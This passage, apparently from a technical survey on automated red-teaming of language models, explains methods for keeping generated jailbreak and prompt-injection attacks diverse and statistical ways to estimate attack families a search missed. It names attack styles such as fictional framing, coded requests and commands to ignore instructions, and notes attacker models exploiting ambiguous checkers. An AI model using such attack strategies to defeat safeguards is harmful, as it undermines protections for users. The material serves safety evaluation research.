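The most direct way to keep attacks varied is to add a term to the reward that grows with the distance between them. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained the language model GPT-2-large to write prompts that made a larger version, GPT-2-xl, produce toxic text. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the output was toxic with the distances between the embeddings of prompts in the same batch. Over two runs, an average of 31% of GPT-2-xl's outputs were toxic with these prompts, compared with less than 1% without them.

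Without the distance term, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the outputs were toxic. The distance term prevented this collapse, but the prompts still covered a narrow range. Several of the published prompts from one run rearrange the same few words about what men and women tell each other.

If attacks are compared only with others in the current batch, the attacker could also repeat the same varied batch forever. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, compared each new attack with everything the attacker had written during training. The reward penalised shared word sequences, measured by Self-BLEU, and similar embeddings, so an idea earned less reward as the attacker repeated it. Against GPT-2, the attacker drew about as many toxic replies as one trained by ordinary reinforcement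 learning, and its attacks were much more varied on both measures. On instruction-following tasks it also drew more toxic replies, so the exploration seems to have led it to attacks that ordinary training missed. But the attacker was trained to score well on the same two measures of variety, so the higher scores are weak evidence that it found new families of attack.

#### Why comparison with the whole history stops working

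*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified a flaw in measuring an attack's novelty by its average similarity to the whole history. Suppose an attacker has written 10,000 attacks and finds an unusual one whose average similarity to them is 0.10. If it writes that attack 100 more times, the average rises only to about 0.11, so the hundredth copy earns almost the same novelty reward as the first. Zhao and colleagues saw attackers repeat outliers in this way, so they compared each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. After 16 copies, the average similarity is 1 and the attack no longer counts as novel.

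They also stopped rewarding attacks for being as harmful as possible and only required them to pass a threshold, on the grounds that a red team has little reason to prefer a toxicity score of 0.96 to one of 0.83. Training automatically raised the weight on success when the attacker fell below the threshold and lowered it when the attacker exceeded it.

They measured the effect with the Vendi score, among other metrics. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines it from the similarities between all pairs of items in a set, and it can be read as the effective number of different items. Two items count as 2 if their similarity is 0, about 1.5 if it is 0.7, and 1 if they are identical. The user chooses the similarity function and so decides which differences count. With embeddings, answers built on different ideas often have a similarity of about 0.7, so two unrelated attacks for the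 same goal could easily count as about 1.5.

At a success rate of about 87%, Zhao and colleagues' attacker had a Vendi score about 45% higher than that of Hong and colleagues' method, but its average embedding distance was only 5% higher (0.378 versus 0.360). Zhao and colleagues also tested a variant that restored the comparison with the whole history. The average distance rose further, but both Vendi scores (one based on embeddings and one on word sequences) fell. Training increased the average distance, which was part of the reward, at the expense of the Vendi scores, which were not.

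A novelty reward can also lead the attacker to write harmless text instead of attacks. When Zhao and colleagues switched to Llama targets with stronger safety training, the success rate of Hong and colleagues' method dropped sharply at its default settings. If the weights are fixed and the target is hard to attack, the attacker can earn reward more easily through novelty than through successful attacks, and novel text is easier to write when it's harmless. The adjustable weight prevented this.

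The judge also affects which attacks the method finds. With a newer safety classifier as the judge, the same method began to find cybersecurity attacks it had missed before. The old classifier had presumably given such attacks no reward, and a novelty term can't make up for the missing reward when an attack must also succeed.

#### Separate goals and a reward for changing style

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divided the work between two models. The first, a language model, produced thousands of attack goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether the reply urges daily exercise. The goals had to be varied but didn't have to work as attacks. The second model, about the size of GPT-3.5 and without safety training, then learned to achieve these goals against GPT-4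 Turbo.

Even when the goals varied, the attacks were alike in form. The attacker might ask for a satirical opinion piece every time and change only the harmful topic. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the attacker write a series of attacks for each goal and rewarded it according to how far each attack was from the most similar earlier one in the series.

They measured that distance after removing the topic from the embeddings. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for topic and one for style. Two satirical pieces on different topics might sit at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), a cosine distance of 0.72. Without the topic number, they are identical. The real method uses the embeddings of all the goals in a batch to define the topic directions, then subtracts the part of each attack's embedding that lies along them.

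The table shows the results for jailbreaks, averaged over three training runs. An attack counts as a success if a general moderation classifier flagged the reply, and a larger distance means more variety.

| Training | Success rate | Overall distance | Distance in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one example in the prompt | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
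| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, reward for departing from past attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with topic removed | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last version recovered much of the stylistic variety of the untrained model and still succeeded on most attempts. However, the published attacks from the novelty-reward baseline looked fairly uniform to Beutel and colleagues, despite their respectable distances from one another. They also found that the attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized length.

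The jailbreak attackers also rarely met their assigned goals. Half of the success reward came from a goal-specific question and half from the general classifier, so an attacker could earn the classifier's half without meeting its goal. Judged by the goal-specific questions, the version with separate goals alone succeeded 15% of the time, and the two that also rewarded departures from past attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. Some of the extra variety in those two may therefore have come from straying from the assigned goals. On prompt injections, where the goal-specific question was the only test of success, the full method achieved 35% of its goals, against 2% for the untrained model. For jailbreaks, multiplying the two halves of the reward would be one way to make both necessary.

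### Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attacks with the highest reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is trained to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

*q*(*y*) = *R*(*y*)/*Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of the rewards of all possible texts. Take the two families from the last section, where A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%. If both have the same number of possible wordings, a perfectly trained GFlowNet gives A 60% of the output and B 40%. Maximising reward alone would give A everything.

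This method is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward is commonly multiplied by the starting model's probability *p*(*y*), which makes the target proportional to *p*(*y*)*R*(*y*). Reinforcement learning with ln *R* as the reward and a drift penalty of β = 1 has the same optimum. The GFlowNet therefore makes a particular trade-off between success and variety, which builders can change by raising *R* to a power. At a power of 10, B's share in the example falls from 40% to 1.7%.

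The proportions also apply to individual texts rather than families. If A has 1,000 possible wordings and B has 10, their total rewards are 600 and 4, and B gets less than 1% of the output. If a faulty classifier also gives a reward of 0.2 to each of a million strings of gibberish, those strings total 200,000, and working attacks from both families together make up only 0.3% of the output.

#### Comparing attacks in pairs

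The standard way to train a GFlowNet on text is to minimise

(ln *Z* + ln *q*(*y*) − ln *R*(*y*))²

over sampled attacks. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so the training has to estimate *Z* as it goes along. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, argue that errors in this estimate make training unstable and can themselves cause mode collapse. Their method compares two attacks at a time:

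(ln(*q*(*y*₁)/*q*(*y*₂)) − ln(*R*(*y*₁)/*R*(*y*₂)))².

*Z* cancels out. If an attacker writes one attack nine times as often as another, but the first attack's reward is only 1.5 times the second's, training on this loss lowers the ratio of their probabilities from 9 towards 1.5. The average loss over pairs is twice the variance of ln *q* − ln *R*, so it is zero only when the probability of each text the attacker can write is proportional to that text's reward.

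The method ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because chance could explain the difference. It also gives a reward of zero to any text whose least likely tokens are too improbable under a reference model, which keeps out gibberish.

Kwon and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter attackers against a target of the same size and generated 1,024 attacks from each. They grouped successful attacks with similar embeddings and counted the groups. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only success reached a 92% success rate and produced three groups. Adding a novelty reward raised the count to four but cut the success rate to 37%. An earlier GFlowNet reached 94% with about 18 groups, and the new one reached 93% with 134.

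Another experiment measured the effects of the pairwise comparison and the guard against gibberish separately. The table shows the number of groups of successful attacks.

| Guard against gibberish | With an estimate of *Z* | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reward multiplied by the reference model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Minimum probability for the whole text | 65 | 78 |
| Minimum probability for the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

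Ignoring near-equal pairs raised the last figure to 121, so replacing the usual guard with a cut-off increased variety more than removing *Z* did, though both helped. The first row matches the prediction from the gibberish arithmetic.

A cut-off that filters out improbable tokens would probably also reject attacks written in a cipher or with scrambled spelling, leaving the attacker unable to produce whole families of attacks. These figures can't measure that loss. The groups are separated by embedding distance, so they are not the same as families.

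Kwon and colleagues' best evidence of real variety comes from training the target to refuse one attacker's attacks and then testing it with another's. After the target had learned from the earlier GFlowNet's attacks, the new attacker still succeeded 23% of the time. In the reverse test, the earlier GFlowNet succeeded 0.03% of the time. The new attacks evidently covered nearly everything the old ones did, and more.

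Zhao and colleagues raise a different objection to GFlowNet attackers. These attackers usually begin by imitating a collection of known attacks, about 3,000 in the earlier work, and nothing in the objective encourages them to look for ideas outside that collection. Proportional sampling can keep a known family of attacks from disappearing, but training can't give a new family a share of the samples until the attacker has written an attack of that kind.

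### Archives with a place for each kind of attack

An archive maintains variety through selection, so it works without any training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the general aim, known as quality-diversity, as a collection of solutions that each perform well and differ from one another. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, divides the possible solutions into the cells of a grid. It picks a solution from the grid, mutates it, works out which cell the result belongs to, and keeps the result if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

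*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to attacks, using a grid with the kind of harm on one axis and the style of attack on the other. According to its successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), *Rainbow Teaming* uses three language models: a target, a mutation operator and a judge. Each attack competes only within its own cell, so a coded request that works 10% of the time can survive beside a fictional framing that works 90% of the time. The search also chooses a cell and tells the operator to write an attack for it, which makes the operator more likely to propose families of attacks it would rarely choose on its own.

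*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a grid of 10 risks and 12 styles. Each run of 1,000 steps produced 120 attacks, one per cell, so each cell got only about eight tries on average. The success rate of the stored attacks rose during the run.

Whoever designs the grid decides which differences between attacks count. If the second axis were prompt length, a search could fill all 120 cells with fictional framings of 12 different lengths and look varied. If the axis is style, an attack from a family the designer didn't list has to go into the nearest column, where it is kept only if it beats a familiar attack that the search may already have refined. The archive can therefore discard the very families that nobody thought of. A column for "none of these" would help, but each of its cells still holds only one attack, so two new families aimed at the same harm would compete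 for the same cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are fixed in advance and that the grid's size limits the number of attacks. They suggest adding categories or storing several attacks per cell. Kwon and colleagues attribute Rainbow Teaming's poor results in their tests on retrained targets to its fixed grid. Against the original target, it found 33 groups of successful attacks, a quarter of Stable-GFlowNet's total. When Kwon and colleagues tried both methods' attacks on Gemma 3 4B, which neither method had targeted, the totals were 31 and 35, too close to show which method did better with only three trials each.

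An attacker can also meet a category's criteria only superficially. If a model labels each attack's style, a fictional framing with a few technical terms might be labeled "technical language" and fill a second cell. Reading a few attacks from each column is a quick way to catch this.

#### Groups without a fixed grid

*Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) describes methods that learn the categories from data, because good ones are often hard to specify in advance. A choice still shapes the categories, but it is less visible. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) let similar prompts form "species" as the search ran, and mostly chose parents from within a species. They compared two measures of similarity, embedding distance and a model's judgment of whether two prompts imply each other. They also compared two grouping rules. The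 first requires every member to be close to the species' best prompt. The second joins prompts through chains of neighbours, so A and C can share a species because both are close to B.

In ten runs of 2,000 evaluations for each combination, the choice of measure changed the structure more reliably than it changed the scores. Chains based on embeddings kept the high-scoring species spread over many of the original topics. Chains based on implication produced a few large species with mixed topics, and most of the high scorers were variants of a few starting prompts. Both reached the same best median score. In every combination, the highest-scoring prompts became less varied in meaning during the search. Having more species did not reliably prevent this, so reporting only the number of species would have hidden the decline.

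#### Showing the operator a varied past

*VendiEvolve* (2026) uses a measure of variety differently, in a search where a language model rewrites programs. It checks whether the whole population is becoming too similar and keeps programs with distinct meanings among the examples given to the model for the next mutation. The method needs no labels or grid. It improved the final result on circle packing, a geometry problem with a numerical score, and preserved useful intermediate designs when generating 3D objects.

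The idea would be easy to try with attacks, because it changes only the operator's context. It might weaken the model's tendency to rewrite attacks towards one form. But circle packing rewards a single best answer, so the improvement on that task doesn't show that a search would find more families of attack.

The signal also depends on the similarity measure. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), which evolves models together with the tasks that test them, the Vendi score of the task collection grew more slowly after about 40 generations. A language-model judge still accepted 71 new tasks around then, about as many as before, and classed 48 of them as novel. Either the embeddings no longer captured real differences or the judge's standards were too loose. Someone would have to read the tasks to find out which, and the same applies to attacks.

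### More randomness in single words

An approach that needs less compute is to make the trained attacker's choice of each next token less predictable. Entropy measures this unpredictability. It is zero when the model always picks the same token and grows as the token probabilities become more even.

Average entropy is a poor measure of how varied an attacker's choice of attack families is. If an attacker chose evenly among eight families, that choice would contribute ln 8, or about 2.1 units of entropy, which is roughly 0.01 per token over a 200-token attack. The attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained without any remedy averaged 1.02 per token, so a complete collapse from eight families to one would lower the average by only about 1%. More variation in details such as the names and places in a crime novel could easily offset that drop.

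Bullwinkel and colleagues first tried adding an entropy bonus to the reward. It applied only to the first five tokens, because an attack's opening usually determines its strategy. The bonus switched on when entropy fell too low and grew when the attacker was performing poorly. With a maximum weight of 0.1, the average embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34 and Self-BLEU fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but the success rate dropped from 83.9% to 73.4%. At 0.15, the bonus overwhelmed the rest of the reward and the attacker wrote incoherent text, so there was little room to tune the weight.

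Their other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation, scales the training updates that raise entropy and those that lower it so that they cancel out, rather than adding a bonus. This kept entropy stable and left the success rate at 83.8%, but the embedding distance stayed at 0.30 and the attacker kept writing thrillers. There was little for the method to correct, because the two kinds of update were already nearly balanced while the attacker was narrowing its strategies.

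The entropy bonus added documentaries, screenplays, training courses and security consultants to the thrillers. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard these as surface changes, since each one places the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. If professional pretexts count as a separate family, the bonus recovered one family but lost ten points. Hong and colleagues had also found that extra randomness adds little coverage, because a small set of dissimilar attacks can still miss most of what works.

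#### Scoring novelty by strategy

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, but they did not test this. One simple version would divide the reward for each success by the number of successes from the same family in its group. In the earlier group of 16 attacks, the thrillers had three successes and a total score of +4.0, while the coded requests had one success and a total of zero. If each successful thriller earned only a third of a point, the totals would be about +1.4 for the thrillers and +1.9 for the coded requests, so the rarer family would gain more.

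This requires labelling every attack during training, and the attacker would learn to exploit the labeller. For example, the labeller might classify a thriller with one encoded word as a coded request. Multiplying the novelty reward by success, as Beutel and colleagues did, at least ensures that failed attacks receive no novelty reward.

### Training against several targets

The remedies so far compare attacks to decide whether they differ. Training against several targets doesn't require this comparison, because the attacker needs different attacks to succeed against different targets. Suppose attacks from family A work on one target 60% of the time and attacks from family B work 10% of the time, while the rates are reversed for a second target. An attacker that always uses A succeeds 35% of the time on average, while one that identifies the target and uses the better family succeeds 60%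 of the time. Rewarding success alone therefore encourages the attacker to keep both families.

OpenAI's GPT-Red relies on this. In each round of training, Wallace and colleagues give the attacker a scenario, a goal, and one of several defenders. The attacker can test drafts on that defender before it submits a final attack, and gets no reward if the attack breaks the rules of the scenario. Training rewards the attacker for succeeding and the defender for resisting and completing its original task.

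A defender that learns also pushes the attacker to change, because an attack stops earning rewards once the defender learns to resist it. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip at such points and recover when it found another approach. The attacker began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and later learned to imitate the defender's reasoning. When they trained only the attacker, it became good mainly against the defender it had practised on, and its strategies were more likely to collapse.

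In preliminary experiments, though, self-play against a single defender often ended with the attacker using a narrow class of strategies. Tava's attackers narrowed in the same way, even though their defender was also learning. Adding more defenders, especially ones that were robust to different attacks, encouraged GPT-Red to look for each defender's weakness.

Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks that worked on one defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so they concluded that the attacker had tailored its strategies. This is reasonable evidence of tailoring but weaker evidence that the attacker found different families of attack. The same idea can fail on a second model because of its wording, and an attack that works only some of the time can fail by chance when it is repeated.

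Much of the other evidence is qualitative. Wallace and colleagues report strong diversity even within one scenario "from qualitative inspection", and publish examples without counting attack families. They also say that attacks imitating the target's reasoning work reliably on a wide range of models, and that they saw many variations of these attacks. A universal attack of that kind would undo the remedy. In the two-target example, a family C that worked 70% of the time on both targets would beat careful tailoring, and the attacker would have no reason to keep A or B.

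Training GPT-Red also took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. A smaller team could still train an attacker against a handful of open models with different weaknesses. It should check the variety of attacks on each target separately, because an attacker that uses one family of attacks per target looks varied overall even though each target's maker sees only one family.

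### Matching the remedy to the cause

Any stage of the search can make the results less varied, and a fix for one stage usually does not help with another. The table lists the causes from this and earlier sections.

| Cause | Sign | What helps | What is unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Few valid attacks in some harm categories, even before the search | A different or helpful-only attacker, a better prompt, or training that rewards real attempts | A novelty reward, since a reworded refusal is still a refusal |
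| Habit | Few families in a neutral chain, with no target involved | Different instructions, a second kind of operator, named tactics or grid cells, varied past attacks as context | More queries with the same operator |
| Seeds | Most successes descend from a few seeds, and a search without seeds finds other families | A limit on seeds per family, and part of the budget without seeds | More seeds of the same kind |
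| Scheduling | A family appears early and then gets few tries | Guaranteed tries for each operator, or an archive that keeps the best attack of each family | A new attacker model |
| Reward | The untrained attacker finds families that the trained one has lost | Novelty scored by family, sampling in proportion to reward, several targets, or an earlier saved version | An entropy bonus on single tokens |

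Checking the causes in this order makes sense because a problem higher in the table can distort the tests below it. For example, an attacker that refuses half the goals will also look repetitive in a neutral chain. Suppose 80% of a search's successes use fictional framing. If the untrained attacker writes valid attacks for every category and covers eight families in its chains, refusal and habit are unlikely explanations. If a search without seeds gives the same 80%, the seeds aren't the cause either. The builder can then run the untrained attacker with the same schedule. If it finds six families of working attacks and the trained one finds two, the reward is the likely cause, and changing the seeds or the schedule would probably waste the budget.

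The builder should test any remedy with a measure that the remedy itself did not use. If the attacker was trained on embedding distance, someone should read the attacks and count the families. If an archive was built on one list of styles, its attacks should be labeled using a different list. The test should also compare attackers at roughly the same success rate, as Zhao and colleagues did, because an attacker can nearly always gain variety by attacking less effectively.

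## Judging what a finished search has missed

A finished search produces a success rate and a set of attacks, but neither directly shows which attack families the search missed. A high success rate can come from one trick that works on every request, and a low one can mean either that the target is robust or only that this attacker was weak.

### Why high and low success rates can mislead

In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 37 attack methods into one framework and tested them on 20 models. Against Grok 4.1 Fast, a multi-turn method called RedQueen succeeded on 1.5% of the harmful requests, while another, X-Teaming, succeeded on 90.5%. A team that tested the model only with RedQueen would probably have concluded that it was safe.

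Averaging success rates over methods can hide one that almost always works. On GPT-5.2, the average across 35 methods was 22.9%, but one of them, EvoSynth, succeeded on 99% of requests. Adding ten methods that never work would lower the average to about 18% without making the model any safer.

A low success rate is evidence of robustness only if the same attacker would have done better against a weak target. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the target is unsafe, and *q*₀ the chance if it is acceptably safe. After *n* independent failures, the odds that the target is unsafe change by a factor of

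((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))^*n*.

Suppose an attacker's valid attacks succeed 40% of the time on an unsafe target and 10% of the time on a safe one. Ten failed valid attacks in a row then shift the odds towards "safe" by a factor of about 58. If the attacker refuses or drifts so often that only 2% of its outputs are valid attacks, the success rates per output fall to 0.8% and 0.2%, and ten failed outputs shift the odds by a factor of only 1.06. If an attacker breaks safe and unsafe targets equally often, its results don't help distinguish them.

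Detecting rare failures takes large samples, even with a good attacker. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, in which every reply is harmless. That result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%. These figures assume roughly independent trials, which a search rarely provides. If 800 attacks descend from a few seeds, they give less information when they fail than 800 independent attacks would.

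One problem with high success rates is that the judge can be wrong. In one of the training tasks for GPT-Red, the system instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and a program checked the reply. An attacker model asked for an answer in Chinese, which made the checker report a violation. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. These cases raise the success rate even though only the checker needs fixing.

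Two success rates can also measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Suppose one team counts an attack on a request as successful if any of 50 tries works, while another allows only one try. If each try works 5% of the time, the first team will report 92% and the second 5%.

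The target's temperature setting also affects how much retrying helps. At temperature zero, a prompt should either always work or never work, so retrying helps little. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures and found that the average single-try success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings. But the success rates of individual prompts spread over a much wider range, which makes retrying more useful.

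Trying each attack only once can also hide attacks that work. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times, with GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge. Many attacks almost never worked, while others succeeded much more often. If an attack works 10% of the time, a search that tries it once has a 90% chance of recording it as a failure. But running 384 attacks 50 times each took 19,200 queries, which could have been used to test new attacks. A sensible compromise is to repeat only the attacks whose families have few or no successes so far.

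### What variety scores leave out

Word overlap and embedding distance can both rate one repeated idea as varied. They have other weaknesses too, and so do family labels.

Word overlap can also make two different tricks look alike if both sit inside the same long template. The score depends, too, on how many texts are compared. If Perez and colleagues had compared each question with 10,000 others instead of 1,000, the highest overlap would probably have been greater, even with the same attacker.

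Average embedding distance has a different weakness, because it combines the number of families and the distance between them in a single number. The table shows three invented sets of 100 successful attacks, with the distance between attacks in the same family set to zero for simplicity.

| Attacks | Distance between families | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two families of 50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
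| Ten families of 10 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| One family of 99 and one attack from another | 0.8 | 0.02 |

The set with two families scores higher than the set with ten. In the last row, the single attack from a new family may be the search's most valuable result, but it raises the average by only 0.02. Real embeddings also vary with the harmful topic and, as Tava's length-matched comparison suggested, with the length of the attack.

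Family labels let a red team count how many kinds of attack a search found, but the count depends on the list of families. A labeller that must pick the nearest label will count a new family as part of an old one. Splitting fictional framing into novels, films and games turns one family into three without any change in the attacks. Labels also describe what is in an attack, which may not be what made it work. It helps to publish the labelling rules and count twice, once with broad families and once with narrow ones. If one attacker finds more families than another under both counts, the result probably doesn't depend on the list.

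#### What Rainbow Teaming's near-zero score measured

In OpenRT's results, methods with similar success can have very different variety scores, and these scores are easy to misread. Wang and colleagues measured variety on one target, GPT-5.2, as the average embedding distance between successful attack prompts. The table shows some of the methods.

| Method | Requests broken | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
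| EvoSynth | 99% | 0.820 |
| Mousetrap | 97.5% | 0.174 |
| JOOD | 65% | below 0.001 |
| PAIR | 38.5% | 0.787 |
| SeqAR | 25% | 0.087 |
| CS-DJ | 15% | below 0.001 |
| GPTFuzzer | 11% | 0.528 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.5% | below 0.001 |
| HADES | 0% | 0.604 |

EvoSynth and Mousetrap succeeded on almost the same share of requests, but EvoSynth's attacks differed much more from one another, which a comparison of success rates would not show. The difference is plausible because EvoSynth evolves attacks at the level of code, while Mousetrap hides requests inside nested logic.

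Rainbow Teaming's score is more puzzling, since the method fills a grid of harms and styles to keep attacks different. The score may reflect a lack of successful attacks to compare, though Wang and colleagues conclude that Rainbow Teaming, like JOOD and CS-DJ, produced virtually identical prompts for different requests. All the published success rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 requests per target. A rate of 0.5% would then mean one successful attack, which leaves no pairs to compare. The formula for the average divides by *n*(*n* − 1), which is zero when *n* = 1, and the software may have returned a zero.

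JOOD and CS-DJ need another explanation, because their success rates imply about 130 successful attacks for JOOD and 30 for CS-DJ. Both attack through images. If they keep the accompanying text nearly fixed, a text encoder will produce nearly the same embedding each time, however different the images are.

HADES's score of 0.604 doesn't fit the published formula, because HADES had no successful attacks to compare. The score may include failed attacks or come from a different run. The same could be true of Rainbow Teaming's score, so the single-success explanation is likely but not certain.

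A better test would use a target on which Rainbow Teaming succeeds, such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, where it broke 73.5% of requests. That is about 147 out of 200, which is plenty for measuring variety. Until then, the near-zero score is poor evidence that the method's attacks are alike. Reporting the number of successes beside each variety score, and leaving the score blank when there are fewer than two, would prevent this confusion.

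A high score partly reflects differences between the requests, because the attacks being compared mostly pursue different ones. The score also doesn't measure how many ways a method can attack the same request, which matters more to a developer who has just blocked one of those ways.

### Estimating unseen families as if they were species

The number of families found only once is a clue to how many have not been found at all. Ecologists use this idea to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Böhme's *STADS* applies their methods to fuzzing, treating program paths as species.

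Take 2,000 valid attacks, label them by family, and suppose that four families appear exactly once. Now remove one attack at random. The chance that it was the only member of its family is 4/2,000, or 0.2%. In that case, it would have looked new to someone who had seen only the other 1,999. The chance that the next attack belongs to a new family should therefore be about the same:

chance of a new family ≈ *f*₁/*n*,

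where *f*₁ is the number of families seen once and *n* is the number of attacks. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes. At 0.2%, the next new family should take about 500 more attacks. Four is a small count, though, so the true chance could easily be half or twice as large.

A related formula, called Chao1, estimates the number of unseen families. If *f*₂ families appear exactly twice, then for large samples

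unseen families ≈ *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

With four families seen once and two seen twice, the estimate is four unseen families, but a slightly longer search may not find them. If they share the 0.2% equally, another 500 attacks would find fewer than one of them on average. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) similarly reports that estimators of the total overshoot when used to predict how many new kinds will appear in a limited number of further samples.

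Böhme tried the method on a week-long AFL run on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, it was less than one in a million. Yet AFL's display made new paths seem more likely at the second check, when the last one was 31 seconds old, than at the first, when it was 18 minutes old. The time since the last discovery depends mostly on luck, so it is a poor guide to when a red team should stop.

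Estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. The figures at 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370 paths, and those at 24 hours imply about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore nearly a fifth higher than the final one, and the 24-hour estimate was lower than the number of paths AFL eventually found. An estimate based on a red team's 2,000 attacks is likely to be at least as uncertain.

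#### The estimate holds only for the same operator

The calculation applies only to the operator, seeds and target that produced the sample. Böhme states this explicitly for AFL, and compares a fuzzer to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh.

This condition matters because the narrowest operators get the most reassuring estimates. Suppose all 2,000 of an attacker's attempts are crime novels. No family appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new family is zero. That is about right for this attacker, whose next attempt will almost certainly be another crime novel, but it is no evidence that the target resists anything else. Similarly, the estimate for a search limited to single messages can fall to zero while every multi-turn family remains untested.

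Selection also biases the estimate. Once a new family becomes a seed, mutating it soon produces more members of that family, so it no longer counts as seen once. The estimate then falls even if many families remain undiscovered. Böhme argues that this bias shrinks as discoveries slow down. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a later study in which existing methods significantly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs when fuzzers used coverage feedback.

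A builder can reduce the problem by counting the runs in which each family appears instead of counting attacks, so that it doesn't matter whether a family had one descendant or a hundred within a run. Suppose 20 runs start independently, six families appear in only one run, and three appear in exactly two. The same formula gives 6²/(2 × 3), or about six unseen families.

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes another check, which is to regroup the inputs and see whether the estimate changes. Fuzzing researchers often group inputs into time intervals, such as 15 minutes, and count how many intervals reach each part of the program. A reliable method should estimate roughly the same total if the intervals last an hour. The paper is a plan for testing 12 estimators this way and has no results yet. For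 attacks, a builder could compare estimates from batches of 50 and 200, and repeat the estimate with broader family labels. If the total changes a lot, it is better not to report it.

### Checking with a second operator

A different operator can find families that the first one cannot produce, and the overlap between their results gives another estimate of the total. Suppose operator A finds 30 families, operator B finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. B found half of A's families. If B also found half of all the others, its 20 families are half of the total:

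total ≈ 30 × 20/15 = 40.

Together the operators found 35 families, so there are about five that neither found. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals by marking some and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find the families A found than any others. Two language models with similar tendencies will usually break this assumption. Suppose there are 100 families, 20 easy to find and 80 hard. Each operator finds any easy family with probability 0.9 and any hard one with probability 0.1. On average, each operator finds 26 families, 17 of which the other also finds. The estimated total is 26 × 26/17, or about 40, and the two lists together contain 35. The builder sees the same totals as before, but the operators have missed 65 families instead of five.

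This can happen even if the operators don't copy each other, as long as the same families are easy for each of them to reach. Getting the second model from another company may not help much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

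Failures of this method can be hard to notice. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used it to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from every log. In simulations where three logs lost records independently, the 95% interval contained the true count about 95% of the time. When the losses were a fifth higher for actions that one log couldn't record, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider.

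Theodoro's live experiment shows the value of a second source that works differently. With two kinds of telemetry log and a record of the system's final state, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs left after 23 exclusions. With only the telemetry logs, whose relays went down together in these runs, it did so in 10. These figures don't apply to attack families, but similar operators can likewise miss the same attacks. A person, or a program that assembles attacks at random from lists, is therefore likely to be a better second operator than another chat model with the same instructions.

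Two operators can also be too different for the estimate to be reliable. If A writes fluent stories and B mostly scrambles spelling, they might find 30 and 20 families but share only three, which would give an estimated total of 200 (30 × 20 / 3). It is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum when the models are similar, and as a possible overestimate when the operators are specialised.

Both lists also need to use the same labels. When Theodoro matched records by what an action did instead of by exact identifier, coverage in one environment fell from 95% to 40%. So the blind labelling recommended for neutral chains is just as important here.

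### Comparing people, fuzzers and language models

An independent attacker can provide concrete examples of what the first search missed, not just an estimate. Most published comparisons count successes, though, so they only partly show what a search missed.

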